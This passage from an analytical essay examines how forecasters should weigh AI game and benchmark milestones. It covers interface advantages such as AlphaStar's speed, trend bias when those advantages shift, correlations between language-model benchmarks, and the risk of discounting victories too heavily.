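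If nobody has run the stricter test, the forecaster has to estimate the delay, for example by dividing the size of the advantage by the rate of progress. An advantage worth 300 rating points, in a field where AI gains 200 points a year, brings the milestone forward by a year and a half. This works only while the system is still improving. GT Sophy became faster than 95% of the drivers in its reference data within a day or two of training. It then took at least nine more days to gain tenths of a second before its lap times levelled off, so more of the same training could not have made up for losing an advantage worth half a second.

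Another estimate uses the completed gaps in the table of cases, which range from 5 months to 4 years. Ace first beat a professional in December 2025, so a gap in that range would put a comparable win at human reaction speed between May 2026 and the end of 2029. Nobody had reported one by December 2026, and the date could be much later if nobody tries.

A milestone should get less weight when it bears only partly on the question. Suppose a forecaster expects some broad capability in 2040 and then sees a game victory that, taken at face value, points to 2030. Giving the victory half the weight moves the forecast to 2035, and giving it a tenth moves the forecast to 2039. If the forecaster also decides that the victory came three years too early because of its interface, it points to 2033 instead. At a tenth of the weight, that correction only moves the forecast from 2039 to 2039.3. When a milestone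 is only weakly related to the question, its exact date affects the forecast too little to be worth arguing about.

A forecaster who has replaced Swift's 2022 win with MonoRace's 2025 win because of Swift's interface advantage should not also halve the milestone's weight for that reason. That would count the advantage twice. A second discount needs a separate reason, such as the narrowness of drone racing.

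The choice of date also determines whether a milestone looks early or late. In early 2019, respondents to Korzekwa's informal poll had on average expected play at AlphaStar's level about nine months later than it arrived, but the matched win they forecast for about 2021 has still not happened. AI looks ahead of schedule if a forecaster records only the aided win, and far behind if they record only the missing matched win. The poll is too small to give either conclusion much weight, but larger surveys can mislead in the same way.

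### Constant and changing bias

Forecasters often care more about how fast AI is improving than about its level on a particular day. An interface advantage distorts a trend line in the same way as errors in METR's human times, so the rate is wrong only if the size of the advantage changes:

measured growth = true growth + change in the advantage

In the following invented example, an AI's true skill starts at 2,000 rating points and rises by 200 a year, and the human champion has 2,800. The other columns show the rating a forecaster would measure if the interface added a constant 300 points, if developers gradually removed a 300-point advantage, and if the advantage grew from zero to 300.

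| Year | True skill | Constant advantage | Shrinking advantage | Growing advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,300 | 2,300 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 2,200 | 2,500 | 2,400 | 2,300 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 2,700 | 2,500 | 2,600 |
| 3 | 2,600 | 2,900 | 2,600 | 2,900 |
| Growth per year | 200 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Champion's level on the trend line | Year 4 | Year 2.5 | Year 5 | Year 2.7 |

The constant advantage makes the AI pass the champion a year and a half early, but a forecaster who knows its size can correct for it by subtracting it. With the shrinking advantage, the forecast is a year too late even though every measurement is at or above the AI's true skill, because the measured line starts too high and rises too slowly.

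Interface advantages often shrink within a single project, because developers tend to tighten the rules after a first success. AlphaStar's rating fell by more than 700 points between January and October 2019, as DeepMind tightened the interface limits and made the task harder. A trend line through those two ratings would suggest that AI was getting worse at StarCraft, even though DeepMind was improving its methods.

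Whether an advantage is constant also depends on the scale. On the Elo scale, 300 extra points turn an even match into an 85% chance of winning, a gain of 35 percentage points. The same 300 points turn a 90% chance into 98%, a gain of only 8. A forecaster plotting win rates would see the advantage shrink although it was still worth 300 points. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has natural units. Ratings express only the chance of beating an opponent, and what counts as an equal step on a combined index depends on its builder's assumptions. A forecaster can therefore check whether a change in the growth rate appears on more than one scale before treating it as real.

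### From one game to general ability

AlphaGo had almost no interface advantage, so its victory was strong evidence that it chose better moves than Lee Sedol. But it could only play Go. An estimate of general capability therefore has to discount a narrow system's win even when the match was fair. In terms of Bayes' rule, *b* is high for this question even when the rules are fair, because a company with enough computing power can build a strong game program whether or not AI in general is improving.

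Language models are different because one model takes many benchmarks, so researchers can measure how far the results agree. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

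A correlation of 0.73 between two tests allows a useful but imprecise prediction. If the scores are jointly normal, a model that is one standard deviation above average on one test should be about 0.73 standard deviations above average on the other. Knowing the first score reduces the uncertainty about the second by about a third, since √(1 − 0.73²) = 0.68.

Factor analysis and related methods test whether a few hidden quantities could explain many correlated scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 language models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set of 39 benchmarks and found that the leading component accounted for about half of the variation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) placed models on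 a single scale and found that a model's position predicted its benchmark scores well, although some specialized models did better or worse than expected in particular fields.

Part of this agreement comes from the spread in release dates. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, so a sample that covers many years produces high correlations. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, tried to remove this effect from the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. The leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation before Zhu subtracted the release-date trend and 59.6% afterward. The sample was too small to estimate the drop precisely, and the range of plausible values includes no drop. Subtracting the trend also removes real progress, because newer models are better partly through better training.

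Zhu then tested transfer by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the others. The hidden benchmarks included four that imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in those four, nearly as much as the 81% explained by a model with three factors. The three-factor model did better only with some prediction methods and did worse with others.

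Some abilities may be less closely linked. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found positive correlations between all the benchmarks it compared, but the correlation between writing code and answering hard general-knowledge questions was only 0.04. Some of its comparisons rest on as few as five models, so the low figure could be an accident of the sample.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at many things at once because developers pay to train each one. Epoch AI sees AlphaGo as an example of the contingent world. Its example of the deep world is the early language models, which overtook specialised programs on many tasks after training on ordinary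 web text. Epoch AI also found a second, weaker component in benchmark scores that separated Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 from their rivals. Those models were strong at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and mathematics, which Epoch AI takes as slight evidence for the contingent world.

How much a milestone should move a forecast depends on whether AI progress in one field carries over to others. If it does, a language model's victory in a programming contest is also evidence about its medical and legal skills. If each field needs its own investment, the forecaster should ask what the developer trained for and how much it spent.

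The correlations in these studies describe systems that attempt every task, so they cannot justify inferring other abilities from the game results of a program like AlphaStar, which has no scores on other tests and would fail them all. GPT-6 Astra's run through World of Warcraft, despite its interface advantage, may be better evidence of general capability than AlphaStar's place in the top league, because the same model also writes software and answers exam questions.

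Even for language models, a win over people on one test is a poor guide to how they compare with people on another. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) put AI models and nine levels of human skill on four separate scales. By August 2026, the best models were above every human level, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On long practical tasks they roughly matched a skilled generalist, and on abstract puzzles they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. These placements are uncertain, because only 6% of the possible test results exist and four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human levels differently. Separate scales still make sense, because most people find the puzzles easy and the science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern, and a single ranking can't show both.

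### Discounting too much

Speed, parallel copies and direct access to data are unfair in a contest, but software keeps these advantages in practical use. According to Canaan and colleagues, a writer named Huang defended AlphaStar's fine control of its units on these grounds. Huang argued that DeepMind's research was meant to help with complex real-world problems, so it was good that the agent had found a strategy that used its strengths.

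Each advantage still needs to be checked against the setting where the system would be used. Direct data access is fully available in software work but may disappear outdoors, which is why Bahnam and colleagues wanted a racing drone that could work in many more places by not needing outside tracking. Fast reactions help when deadlines are short, but hardly at all when a person has to approve every step.

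Running parallel copies of a model can save money when checking their answers is cheap. Suppose a model solves a task on one attempt in five, and each attempt costs $2. A solved task then costs $10 on average if a test program checks the answers for free, $60 if a person checks each attempt for $10, and $260 if each check costs $50. A professional who charges $200 for the task would cost more than the model in the first two cases and less in the third.

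Someone who discounts each advantage in turn can end up barely updating at all. A forecaster might start with *b* at 0.15, then raise it to 0.4 because the AI reacted quickly, to 0.6 because it had exact data, to 0.75 because the human opponents had little time to prepare, and to 0.85 because the rules suited a machine. The estimate after the win falls from 0.72 to 0.49, 0.39, 0.34 and finally 0.31, almost the same as the prior of 0.30. Any one of these steps may be reasonable, but after all of them hardly any victory could change the forecaster's mind.

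One check is to ask how much a loss would have changed the estimate. With *b* at 0.85, a loss should lower it only to 0.22. A forecaster who would have taken a loss as proof that AI was far behind can't consistently dismiss a win as meaningless, because both judgments depend on *b*.

The former semi-professional who commented on Korzekwa's article argued that critics could keep finding new objections. If DeepMind had found a fair action rate, they could have complained about AlphaStar's perfect precision. If it had given the program a virtual mouse, they could have complained that human eyes can't take in the whole screen at once. He thought the matches already gave a good idea of how people would lose a fair fight. Others in the discussion disagreed because the agents on the public ladder rarely scouted their opponents, did not change plans mid-game, and became confused in ways that a person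 would not. That objection applies whatever the interface, so it is a better reason to discount the milestone than another complaint about clicking.

Korzekwa agreed with the critics that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but he did not dismiss the result. He thought that either AI could plan ahead, balance competing priorities and develop tactics that worked, or a task that seemed to need those abilities could be done at a high level without them. Both possibilities matter for forecasting automation. If StarCraft needed less planning than people thought, the same may be true of some jobs, and software could take them over sooner than their difficulty suggests. A forecaster who decides that a win was not evidence of planning should revise the estimate of how much planning the task required.

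The best way to avoid discounting milestones indefinitely is to write down in advance which result would count. For o1-ioi, a sceptic could have said that a gold-level score would count once a system achieved it with 50 submissions, and that condition would have been met about five months later. Another commenter on Korzekwa's article made a testable prediction. He was about 75% confident that agents trained by the methods of the time would not beat top professionals at Dota 2 in a mode that forces players out of their favourite line-ups, even with 100 times the computing power, unless there was another advance in AI as significant as deep learning. No laboratory appears to have tested this.
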